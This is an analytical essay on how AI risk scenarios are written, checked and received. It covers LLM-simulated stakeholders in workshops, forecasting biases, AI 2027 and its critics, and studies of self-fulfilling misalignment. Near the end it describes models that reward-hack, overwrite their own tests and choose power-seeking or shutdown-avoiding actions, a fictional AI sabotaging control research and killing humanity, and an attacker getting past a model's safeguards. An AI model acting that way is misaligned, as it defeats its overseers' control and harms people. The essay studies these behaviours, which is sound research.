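Govers and colleagues report that structured methods had a clear advantage over free-form brainstorming, which they therefore dropped from the kidney workshops. Their ratings support this more strongly for empathy mapping than for the Futures Wheel. Chatbot risks from empathy mapping scored higher than free-form ones on all six measures, including plausibility (4.03 against 3.72) and novelty (1.90 against 1.79). Risks from the Futures Wheel scored higher for severity but lower for plausibility and probability.

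Plausibility also fell with each ring of the wheel, from 3.69 in the first to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third, as one would expect of longer chains of events. A group can use the outer rings to find unfamiliar scenarios, but it should leave time to explain how each step leads to the next. With so few teams, the differences between methods are no more certain than the effects of AI.

### What teams wanted from the tool

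Most teams turned to the tool when they ran out of ideas or time. One participant said that nobody wanted to use it "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". This matches the advice from brainstorming experiments to start alone and look at other people's entries later. Another participant noticed that when the team was in a hurry, it became less critical of the tool's suggestions.

People particularly liked the tool's help with tedious work. Teams regularly used it to group their notes, and several participants also wanted it to transcribe and summarise the discussion. Professionals who study possible futures seem to value the same kind of help. In the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), they named saving time more often than any other benefit of AI, with 39 per cent choosing it.

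Participants also liked reading about real incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots. An incident gives a scenario writer a sequence of events that has already happened. It can also keep the group close to the present, because incident reports only cover systems that already exist.

In the chatbot workshops, people who had used the tool felt less anxious about being responsible for the product (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5). They were also more comfortable recommending it to friends and family (2.74 against 1.97). Govers and colleagues count both as improvements, but an exercise meant to find dangers shouldn't necessarily leave people feeling better about the product. Teams with AI also listed more than twice as many benefits, which may have reassured them.

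### Simulated stakeholders in a network

Zhou and colleagues used a model to play people who weren't in the room. For the same kind of product, a chatbot companion, their program works in five steps:

1. It starts with a few roles, such as developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator.
2. The model answers as each role in turn and names other people whom the chatbot would affect or who could influence it. The program merges roles that mean much the same and repeats the step until it finds no new ones or reaches a set limit.
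3. The program links each role to the ones it named, then removes weak links and loops. In the version that worked best, the roles form a "small-world" network, made up of close clusters with a few links between them.
4. The model answers as each role again, this time listing risks over several rounds. In each round, it sees only the risks from roles whose links lead to the one it is playing.
5. The program ranks the risks by the positions in the network of the roles that raised them.

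One can rank roles by how many links they have or by betweenness, which counts how often a role lies on the shortest path between two others. In a made-up network, four company roles, including a designer, all have links to one another, and so do four roles in children's lives, including a teacher. A parent has only two links, one to the designer and one to the teacher.

The parent has fewer links than anyone else, but all 16 shortest paths between someone at the company and someone in the other cluster pass through the parent. The designer and the teacher each lie on 15 shortest paths, and the other six roles lie on none. Ranking by betweenness, which is based on these paths, would therefore put the parent's risks first instead of last, where ranking by links would put them. Zhou and colleagues expected people who connect separate groups to notice risks that each group would miss.

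The researchers compared versions of the program with two simpler approaches. The table shows the novelty scores, which they converted from a three-point scale to a five-point one. All the network versions in the table ranked risks by betweenness.

| Version | Novelty |
|---|---|
| One model answering as an expert | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders, no network | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, 5 fixed roles | 2.36 |
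| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | 3.12 |
| Random network, growing from 5 roles | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, growing from 5 roles | 3.48 |

The best version scored 1.16 points above the single model and 0.50 above the stakeholders without a network, though the 0.50 gap is less than a third of a point on the raters' original scale. Most of the improvement seems to come from adding roles. With only five roles, the network did about as well as the single model, and letting it find more raised the score by 1.12. Replacing random links with a small-world network added 0.26, and ranking by betweenness instead of by number of links added 0.30. An organiser without the software could try the easiest part, asking a model who else a technology affects.

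### Which risks did the raters score?

The novelty scores leave out the risks that matter most to the claim, which are those the program produced and no practitioner had thought of. Experts had rated 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners listed in earlier workshops. Zhou and colleagues used embeddings to find possible matches between the program's risks and that list, then checked them by hand. They found matches for 108 of the 244, or 44 per cent, and used only these in the evaluation.

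The scores therefore measure how often the program found the more unusual items on a human list, but not the quality of its wholly new risks. No version of the program produced a match for 136 of the practitioners' risks.

The word "novel" needs some caution here. One of the highest-rated risks, which came from the simulated parent, was that users would depend on the chatbot instead of real relationships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already described this harm.

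The human list may not have come entirely from people either. The researchers say it came from eight chatbot workshops in the study by Govers and colleagues, in which participants started without a list of risks. But that study describes only five chatbot workshops in which participants had no AI tool. Unless there were other workshops without one, participants in at least three of the eight could have asked a model for ideas.

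### Starting a team from a list

A second experiment tested whether the program's output helps people think. Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young, frequent chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Six teams read a report containing risks from the network, and the other five read one with the same number of risks from the practitioners. All the teams then made a Futures Wheel.

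| Average risks per team | Network's list | Practitioners' list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third ring | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Total | 21.1 | 15.6 |

The difference came entirely from the outer rings. Teams with the network's list also found more social, economic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4), while the other teams found slightly more privacy and security risks.

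This is more direct evidence than the novelty scores, because it concerns what people did with the list. But 11 teams is a small sample, and the researchers counted and classified the risks without asking anyone to rate their quality. The wording of the lists may explain part of the result. Many of the network's entries included a consequence, such as a user taking medicine incorrectly after misunderstanding the chatbot's advice. Some of the practitioners' entries were as brief as "Possibilities of scams", which gives a team less to build on.

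Every team started with a list, so the experiment can't show that either list was better than no list. The fixation experiments described earlier suggest that reading 20 risks first could make people's ideas less varied, even if it helps them write more.

### Breadth from simulated participants

Fröhling and colleagues asked a model to answer as six participants who differed in their attitudes to AI rather than their occupations: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic and enthusiastic. Each participant worked through three rounds of a Futures Wheel without seeing the others' answers. The model then separated risks from benefits and removed duplicates. In a trial without the different attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the consequences in the last round were risks.

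The researchers ran the program 30 times for each of four products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative and a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product, which amounted to 27 to 47 distinct risks.

When a model repeated the same task 30 times, the number of different risks and benefits stopped growing after about 20 runs, and the mix of categories barely changed between runs. This may mean only that the model had reached the limit of what it could generate, as can happen when a group starts repeating itself.

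For comparison, 42 experts and 42 lay people completed Futures Wheels alone, for every product except the chatbot. Without AI, the experts found 7 to 17 distinct risks per product, while the simulated participants' lists had 26 to 32. Experts who could ask a model for suggestions found 23 to 32, about as many as the simulated participants.

Other experts judged 93 per cent of the simulated participants' risks to be systemic, or able to affect society widely, compared with fewer than half in most of the human groups. However, the model had been told in the final round to describe a systemic consequence, and it used phrases such as "weakened societal stability", which sound systemic whatever the cause. Raters found the human risks less novel than the simulated ones, but more likely and more severe.

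Govers and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In their workshops, the risks people wrote were more systemic and long-term, while those the AI generated were mostly about what the model could get wrong. The instructions probably explain the contradiction, because they required the tool to give a specific, actionable risk in under ten words. Organisers who use a model can therefore expect the kind of risk they ask for, and changing the request could produce a wider range.

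The simulated participants' lists also contain more repetition than the counts suggest. Three of the 21 published risks for the chatbot are that widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems, that mental health emergencies rise and burden healthcare systems, and that deteriorating physical and mental health increases the burden on healthcare. An editor who asked whether the same action would prevent all three would probably merge them.

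### What the experts added

Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven senior specialists about the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app. The specialists found the lists broad and liked not having to start from a blank page, but they set some risks aside. Data breaches, for example, could happen with any AI product, and one specialist doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion".

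The specialists added 19 risks of their own. In one, a child tells the toy about being abused and the information never reaches a school or the police. In others, children grieve when a company discontinues the toy, or a griefbot takes over funeral arrangements that families and religious communities used to handle. In another, local governments use the assisted-dying app to pressure vulnerable people.

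These additions are much closer to scenarios than most of the model's entries are. The abuse case has a person, an action and a point at which help fails to arrive. One of the model's entries for the toy, "Trust in educational institutions collapses widely", has none of these. The researchers conclude that simulated participants should supply breadth and experts judgement. The interviews suggest that experts also supply causes, which a scenario needs even more than a list of risks does.

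The agreement between these studies is weaker support than it may seem, because Quercia co-wrote all three, Bogucka co-wrote two, and all three included a chatbot companion. Other researchers would need to find the same benefits with different products, and preferably with full scenarios about more dangerous systems.

### Are simulated people caricatures?

One practical reason to simulate experts is that few people know enough about both AI development and a particular area of risk, as participants noted at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They discussed replacing or supplementing human experts with simulated ones when estimating risks, preferably within a structured process like the one used for human experts. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) describes a system that assembles a panel of up to eight simulated specialists, who read and build on each other's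 work in a shared document. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) proposes using simulated experts to generate scenarios about social and environmental problems.

The objection is that a simulated nurse is only a model's impression of a nurse, based on what people have written, and much of what nurses know about how a ward works may never have been written down. The impression may also be a stereotype. Zhou and colleagues warn that their simulated stakeholders could become "algorithmic caricatures" of marginalised communities, and say that they should not replace real participation.

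Real people can contradict such stereotypes. In the study of chatbot stories, writers of colour described undesirable impacts less often than White writers did. A model asked to write as a person of colour might well have produced the warnings about discrimination that the researchers had expected.

Simulating many people doesn't produce independent views, because the same model plays them all. If 12 simulated nurses describe the same accident, an editor shouldn't count that as agreement among 12 people.

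The experiments support the claim that giving a model many roles produces a wider range of risks than asking it once as an expert. None of them shows that simulated people cover a wider range than a varied group of real people, and the 136 unmatched risks and 19 additions are evidence that simulated people miss many risks. A simulated pharmacist can remind a group that chatbots give advice about medicines, but the group should ask a real pharmacist how a pharmacy would catch a mistake.

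A better test would give the same question to 20 real pharmacists and to a model playing 20 pharmacists. Editors who didn't know the source of each answer would merge the answers and count the risks that came from only one side. Other pharmacists would then judge whether those risks could happen. This would show whether the model adds plausible risks that the real group missed, which matching the model's answers against a human list cannot show.

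### Using a model in a scenario workshop

Before a workshop, organisers can ask a model whom a technology would affect, then invite some of those people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their network this way to decide whose experience is worth the cost of recruiting them.

Writers should do the first round without AI, for the same reason that they shouldn't yet see one another's entries. Afterwards, a language model can group the scenarios and identify gaps, though a person should check the groups.

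When people write again, a hint such as "food supply, no attacker" is probably better than a finished paragraph. It directs a writer to an empty part of the grid but leaves the plot open, so two people with the same hint can still write different stories. If the group wants complete scenarios from a model, it can ask for them last, using several sets of instructions.

Models can also write stories for people to respond to, as GPT-4 did for Barnett and colleagues' survey about remedies. The task suited a model well because the researchers had already chosen the harms and wanted each story to illustrate only one.

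Every entry should record whether a person or a model wrote it, and which model and instructions the writer used, so that editors can tell whether repeated ideas are independent. Govers and colleagues marked AI text with special symbols on the whiteboard.

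## What do published scenarios do to public beliefs, and can they do harm?

People in a workshop see dozens of scenarios, hear the objections and know which alternatives the group set aside, while most readers of a published scenario see only one polished story. Psychology research suggests that a vivid story usually makes its outcome seem more likely, which can make readers' beliefs more accurate if they had underestimated that outcome, but less accurate if they hadn't.

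### Why detail persuades

The ten-step vignette described earlier had about an 11 per cent chance of coming true, although each step was 80 per cent likely given the ones before. Adding an eleventh step couldn't raise that figure, but extra steps often make a story more believable because they explain how the ending comes about.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They tested it on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The second scenario is a special case of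 the first, so it can't be more likely, but the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could notice the inconsistency. Someone who reads a single AI scenario is in the same position. The scenario may well seem more likely to them than "AI causes a catastrophe by 2040" would seem, even though that claim covers the scenario and every other route to catastrophe.

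Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even when people learn nothing new. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did. A second experiment, about a university football team, had a similar result.

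Imagining an event makes it seem more likely only if the event is easy to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, students who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to get it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A scenario could make people more sceptical if they can't picture its most important step.

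Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which forecasters considered detailed scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Afterwards they raised their probabilities for so many futures that the probabilities of mutually exclusive ones added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and who usually forecast better. Their willingness to consider each story seems to have made their probabilities less consistent. A workshop that asks for probabilities should therefore ask for those of all the possible outcomes together, including "something else", and check that they add up to 100 per cent.

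The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related "good-story bias" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. People learn much of what they know about possible futures from films and novels, so futures that would make a good film seem familiar and realistic. Humanity suddenly dying out without a fight would make a poor plot, but it may be more likely than a heroic victory over invading robots. Bostrom advised giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. In AI scenarios, the bias favours a cunning machine that outwits its makers over a farming system that fails after people have forgotten how to grow food without it. Workshop critics have seen the same films, so they may reject the dull scenario too quickly.

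### When detail corrects a mistake

Broad questions cause errors too, because people forget what a category contains. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches, that figure should have risen to 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. Someone who can't think of a way for AI to cause a disaster may be making the same mistake.

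Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained such results with support theory. On this theory, people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true and not B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

"Unpacking" a category into its parts usually brings more evidence to mind and so increases support for the category. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated what share of US deaths had various causes.

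| Cause of death | Estimate for the whole category | Total of estimates for its parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | about 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | about 8% |

Unpacking natural deaths into heart disease, cancer and other illnesses made the students' estimate more accurate. The students had already overestimated unnatural deaths, so unpacking those into accidents, murders and other causes made their estimate less accurate. A collection of AI disaster scenarios could likewise make readers' estimates more or less accurate, and there are no actual rates to check them against.

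The formula suggests including both good and bad endings as a precaution. A collection with only one kind of ending will tend to make readers think that ending more likely, whatever the quality of the stories. Suppose catastrophe has a support of 1 and safety a support of 3, so a reader puts the risk at 1/4, or 25 per cent. If a set of disaster stories doubles the support for catastrophe, the reader's estimate rises to 2/5, or 40 per cent. If equally detailed stories about safety double the support for safety too, the estimate returns to 2/8, or 25 per cent.

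Multiplying steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall, and Trump won. A candidate who survives three stages has shown strengths that help with the next three, so the later figures should have been higher. AI scenarios have the same problem. If governments have already failed to stop two dangerous projects, they are probably less likely to stop the third. Raising the probability of each of ten steps from 80 to 95 per cent raises the chance of the whole scenario from about 11 per cent to about 60 per cent.

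The product also covers only one path. If 20 mutually exclusive paths each have a 2 per cent chance and all end in catastrophe, their combined chance is 40 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way in *One Extinction Scenario*, their online explanation of the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. They wrote the scenario because stories can be compelling in a way that dry argument isn't, but they warn readers not to fixate on it. Where they could, they gave the plot several options to show that none leads anywhere good.

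Those options illustrate their claim but can't establish it, because the same two people chose them and decided how each would end. A reader who wants to know whether most paths end badly has to look at the general argument and at stories by people who disagree.

### What AI risk messages change

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, tested the common objection that publishing extinction scenarios draws attention away from problems such as biased algorithms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

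This is good evidence against distraction, at least in the short term, because the samples were large and the researchers had registered their plans in advance. But a headline takes a few seconds to read, and a long scenario might have a larger effect. The experiments also can't show what happens over months, when campaigns compete for politicians' time.

Stories do change minds on other subjects, though usually not by much. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined 37 studies that compared the beliefs of people who had read or watched a story with those of people who hadn't. The average correlation was 0.17, so the story explained about 3 per cent of the differences in belief. A small average effect could still matter if millions of people read a story.

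### How people read 24 failure scenarios

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, used much shorter scenarios about everyday failures. They wrote 24 scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 types of failure, and based most of them on real incidents. In one, a cook asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and Waso suggests a recipe that contains nuts.

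Eight experts in responsible AI checked the scenarios, with four assigned to each. They first chose the types of failure that best explained what had happened, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether they agreed with it. At least three of the four agreed for 21 of the 24 scenarios. The researchers moved two of the others to a different type and settled the third by discussion.

Agreeing with an explanation is easier than reaching it independently. For four of the 21 scenarios, at least three experts had also picked another type of failure. The check shows the scenarios mostly illustrate what they were meant to, but it didn't test how likely they are.

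In August 2025 the researchers gave 960 people in the United States one scenario each. Half saw only the situation, such as cooking for the friend, and had to say what might go wrong. The other half also read about the failure. Everyone then described a possible consequence and rated how likely it was.

When the researchers asked about AI in general, the negative effects people named were mostly broad, such as job losses (12.8 per cent of answers) and environmental damage (11.6 per cent). When given a scenario, people also named injuries, legal trouble, lost money and punishment at work. The consequences they named depended more on the situation than on the type of failure. A chatbot that can't name an African country beginning with K and one that puts nuts in a nut-free recipe fail at common sense in the same way, but people expected false beliefs from the first and bodily harm from the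 second. People also tended to name the same consequences whether or not they had read about the failure.

Given that last result, a workshop organiser may be able to get a good range of harms by describing a situation and letting the writers decide what goes wrong. This would also avoid giving everyone the same plot.

Even so, when asked what could go wrong, few people mentioned malicious use or how companies collect training data, while 27 per cent mentioned made-up answers and 28 per cent mentioned poor-quality ones. People seem to notice failures they have met as users. The scenarios may have added to this, because most cast the reader as the person using Waso.

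Participants thought most of the failures and consequences were likely, whereas people in an earlier survey thought most abstract chatbot risks were unlikely. Li and colleagues suggest that a concrete story makes the risk easier to relate to. The conjunction fallacy would produce the same difference, and so would the choice of scenarios, since real incidents ought to seem likely. Nobody randomly assigned people to an abstract or a concrete version of the same risk, so the study can't separate these explanations.

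The sample was also unusual in that 93 per cent of participants used generative AI. Each version of a scenario had only about 20 readers, and none of the scenarios involved the loss of control or the mass deaths that longer AI scenarios describe.

### How AI 2027 came about

*AI 2027* is the best-known long scenario. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research, and China steals the company's leading model. By late 2027, staff find signs that the newest AI, Agent-4, is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. A committee of company and government figures then votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

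Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. Play begins in April 2027 of the story, the last point at which the team thought its predictions were anywhere close to robust. Most games ended with superintelligence, but the route varied. Sometimes China invaded Taiwan, sometimes the AI did what people wanted, and a few games escalated to a world war.

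The team therefore saw many futures but gave readers one, which splits near the end. The exercises may have made the team less certain about what happens after April 2027, but it is hard to convey that uncertainty in a detailed narrative.

Hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027*. Those who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the team could adjust its computing figures late in the process, but that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives two reasons for not changing the date: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and it "would be annoying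 to change". Criticism is more likely to affect a scenario's main assumptions if the organiser asks for it before anyone writes the details.

The team added the second ending partly because it feared that a single ending would seem too confident. Lifland said they tried for some time to write a good ending in which people had long enough to solve the technical problems, but couldn't make the politics realistic. In the published version, people have only a few months and some luck.

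Even the race ending is less certain than it looks. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, and said many of the authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote it. They also had to give the AI particular goals, which readers will remember, but they thought those goals were perhaps 10 or 20 per cent likely.

### Readers and critics

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of what the team had expected. But nobody surveyed readers before and after, so these figures don't show whether the scenario changed their beliefs. Lifland believes many people rightly came to think that powerful AI could arrive soon, and that newcomers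 to AI safety now have a clearer picture of the danger. That picture is mostly of one path, though, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios followed.

Several critics thought the story in *AI 2027* moved too fast. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms wrote that, as far as anyone could tell, none of the authors expected events to go as quickly as the story shows. They imagined the most plausible next step each time, which leaves out delays. Replying to a reader's more gradual scenario, the AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 per cent chance. None is likely enough to enter the story, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

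The same method leaves out surprises that would speed events up or change their direction. Lifland gave the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will never include it, although the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about 67 per cent. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more such events, but recognised that each would have given critics something implausible to attack. A group could avoid the problem by rolling dice for a few of these events, as in Walton's storytelling game, but with realistic odds.

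As Steve Newman read it, the forecast behind the story needed AI to make its own development about 250 times faster. Newman questioned whether this was possible, because if 1 per cent of the work can't be sped up, automation can make the whole process at most 100 times faster. The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AI systems better than the best human researchers could do every part of the work. Greenblatt agreed that a shortage of computing power might still hold them back, so that remains the main point in dispute.

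Peter Johnson found a flaw in one of the models used to estimate dates. The model could be run on the assumption that each doubling in the length of task an AI can complete takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Johnson pointed out that the model would therefore predict AGI within a few years from almost any starting point. The team admitted that it had built this part quickly, but said it had relied more on another model. Lifland later told AXRP that Johnson and a critic known as titotal had found real problems, and that the team had changed the model. Lifland still rejected titotal's view that such forecasts have little value.

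Wei Dai objected that Agent-4 should have realised people were about to catch it and fought back. Kokotajlo had already considered this. He answered that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, and that the objection counts mainly against the slowdown ending, since the AI gets its way in the race ending. If Wei Dai is right, the hopeful slowdown ending is less plausible than the race ending.

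### How the forecasts have moved

The title made the date the most memorable part of the scenario. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but it was not their median, the year by which they thought AGI 50 per cent likely. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 per cent in 2028, 15 per cent in 2029 and 40 per cent later or never. The mode is then 2027 and the median 2029.

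The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that newspapers including *The Guardian* compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change of mind look larger than it was. It lists these medians for AGI, meaning AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
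| January 2024, when the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The two authors' forecasts were 11 years apart when they began and three years apart at publication. Working on the same story and models may have brought their forecasts closer, although Lifland mentions several other reasons, including AI progress.

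In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. They later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. By then their forecasts were moving earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for when coding would be automated from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change.

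The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the story. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

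The date in the title now looks much more plausible than it did a year ago. The update depends heavily on METR's estimate, which could plausibly have been anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model implied a less than 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November. The team doesn't yet know why the model was wrong.

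An early date also wouldn't confirm the rest of the plot, because AI could automate research in 2027 without China stealing a model or an AI turning on its makers. Jan Kulveit has bet the team $800 against its $100 that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate by April 2028 than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which makes sense only if he is at least 89 per cent sure of winning.

### Could a scenario help someone cause harm?

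A story about misuse might give the idea to someone who would act on it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes the danger of a general idea from that of the detailed information needed to carry it out. It also describes an "attention hazard", in which discussion shows which of many already public ideas is worth pursuing.

Public warnings appear to have done harm in at least one case. In *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004), the journalist Alan Cullison published a 1999 memo from a computer that al-Qaeda leaders had used. Its author wrote that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. The memo may exaggerate, but it suggests that repeated warnings can draw attention to a weapon even when they contain no instructions.

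Most AI scenarios probably add little to this danger, because films and news reports already cover the same general ideas. The risk is greater when an idea is unusual, or when a writer answers every question about how an attack would work with more technical detail. A scenario can explain why an attack succeeded without explaining how to carry it out. To find the race ending of *AI 2027* plausible, readers must believe that a superintelligent AI could make a biological weapon, but they don't need instructions for making one.

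Editors can cut any detail that doesn't affect what a defender should do, and send the full version privately to people who could fix the weakness when it contains details defenders need. Workshop organisers also need to check the shared document, since its drafts and comments may still contain details that the editors removed from the final text.

Keeping scenarios secret also has drawbacks. Critch and Tsimerman published their extinction stories partly to build public support for preventing such outcomes, and officials can't test a policy against a scenario they never see.

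### Could AI models learn from the stories?

Language models are trained on text that includes stories about AI systems that lie, seek power and resist control. A model might learn from these stories how AI systems behave, and then behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In early 2025 Hu and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers trained models on invented documents that described Anthropic's Claude as an AI that does this but contained no examples of it. The models became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and sometimes tried to overwrite the tests meant to check their code. Further training of the kind companies use before release removed the most serious behaviour, but some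 smaller effects remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further by training models from scratch. Their four main models differed only in how much text about AI was in their training data. They described thousands of situations and asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between a good action and a harmful one that would help it gain power or avoid shutdown. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 designs its successor.

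| What the model read | Harmful choices, situations covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect, which didn't spread to situations they hadn't covered. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so a score of 51 per cent doesn't show a strong preference for harm. The second row is more worrying for writers, because it suggests that ordinary text about AI already makes models behave somewhat worse. But the filter removed news, research and discussion along with fiction, so the result doesn't show that stories were responsible.

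All four models then went through the same further training to turn them into assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made harmful choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model whose training included documents about good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained with documents about misbehaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. However, the harm lasted when they added documents about misbehaviour only near the end of the first stage of training.

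The models were far smaller than the leading ones and were tested on questions with two options, so the study doesn't show whether they would misbehave in a real task. Training was also too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text, or roughly 5 billion tokens (words and parts of words), which is as much text as tens of thousands of novels. A single published scenario would add far less, even if thousands of people quoted it.

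These results give AI companies a reason to choose training data carefully, but they give writers little reason to stop publishing. The largest improvement came from adding text about AI that behaves well, without removing anything. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action, explains why it would be wrong and decides against it. People who write hopeful scenarios could include such a scene, which would also show human readers why the AI didn't take over, something they are likely to ask.

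## How do experts, companies and governments use the scenarios?

Some people read scenarios to help them make decisions. An AI company has to choose which tests a new model must pass before release, and a government has to choose which disasters to prepare for. In the grid attack scenario from the section on repetition, criminals use an AI to wreck the largest transformers in a country's power grid. Specialists could turn this scenario into a test for an AI model, play it as a game, include it in a government's plans or use it to check a proposed law.

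People have used other AI scenarios in all four ways. They usually describe the discussion in detail but rarely identify a decision that it changed.

### From a scenario to a test

Before anyone can test for a scenario, someone has to turn it into a threat model, which sets out who causes the harm, what the AI must be able to do, how the events unfold and what damage results.

| Part of the threat model | In the grid attack | What a company needs to find out |
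|---|---|---|
| Actor | A gang with some hacking experience but no knowledge of power grids | How easily such people could get access to the model |
| Capability | The AI finds weaknesses in control software and explains how to exploit them | Whether the model can do this |
| Path | The gang gets round the model's safeguards, enters the network and damages transformers before staff notice | Which steps the gang couldn't manage without the AI |
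| Harm | Months without power | How long it would take to replace the transformers |

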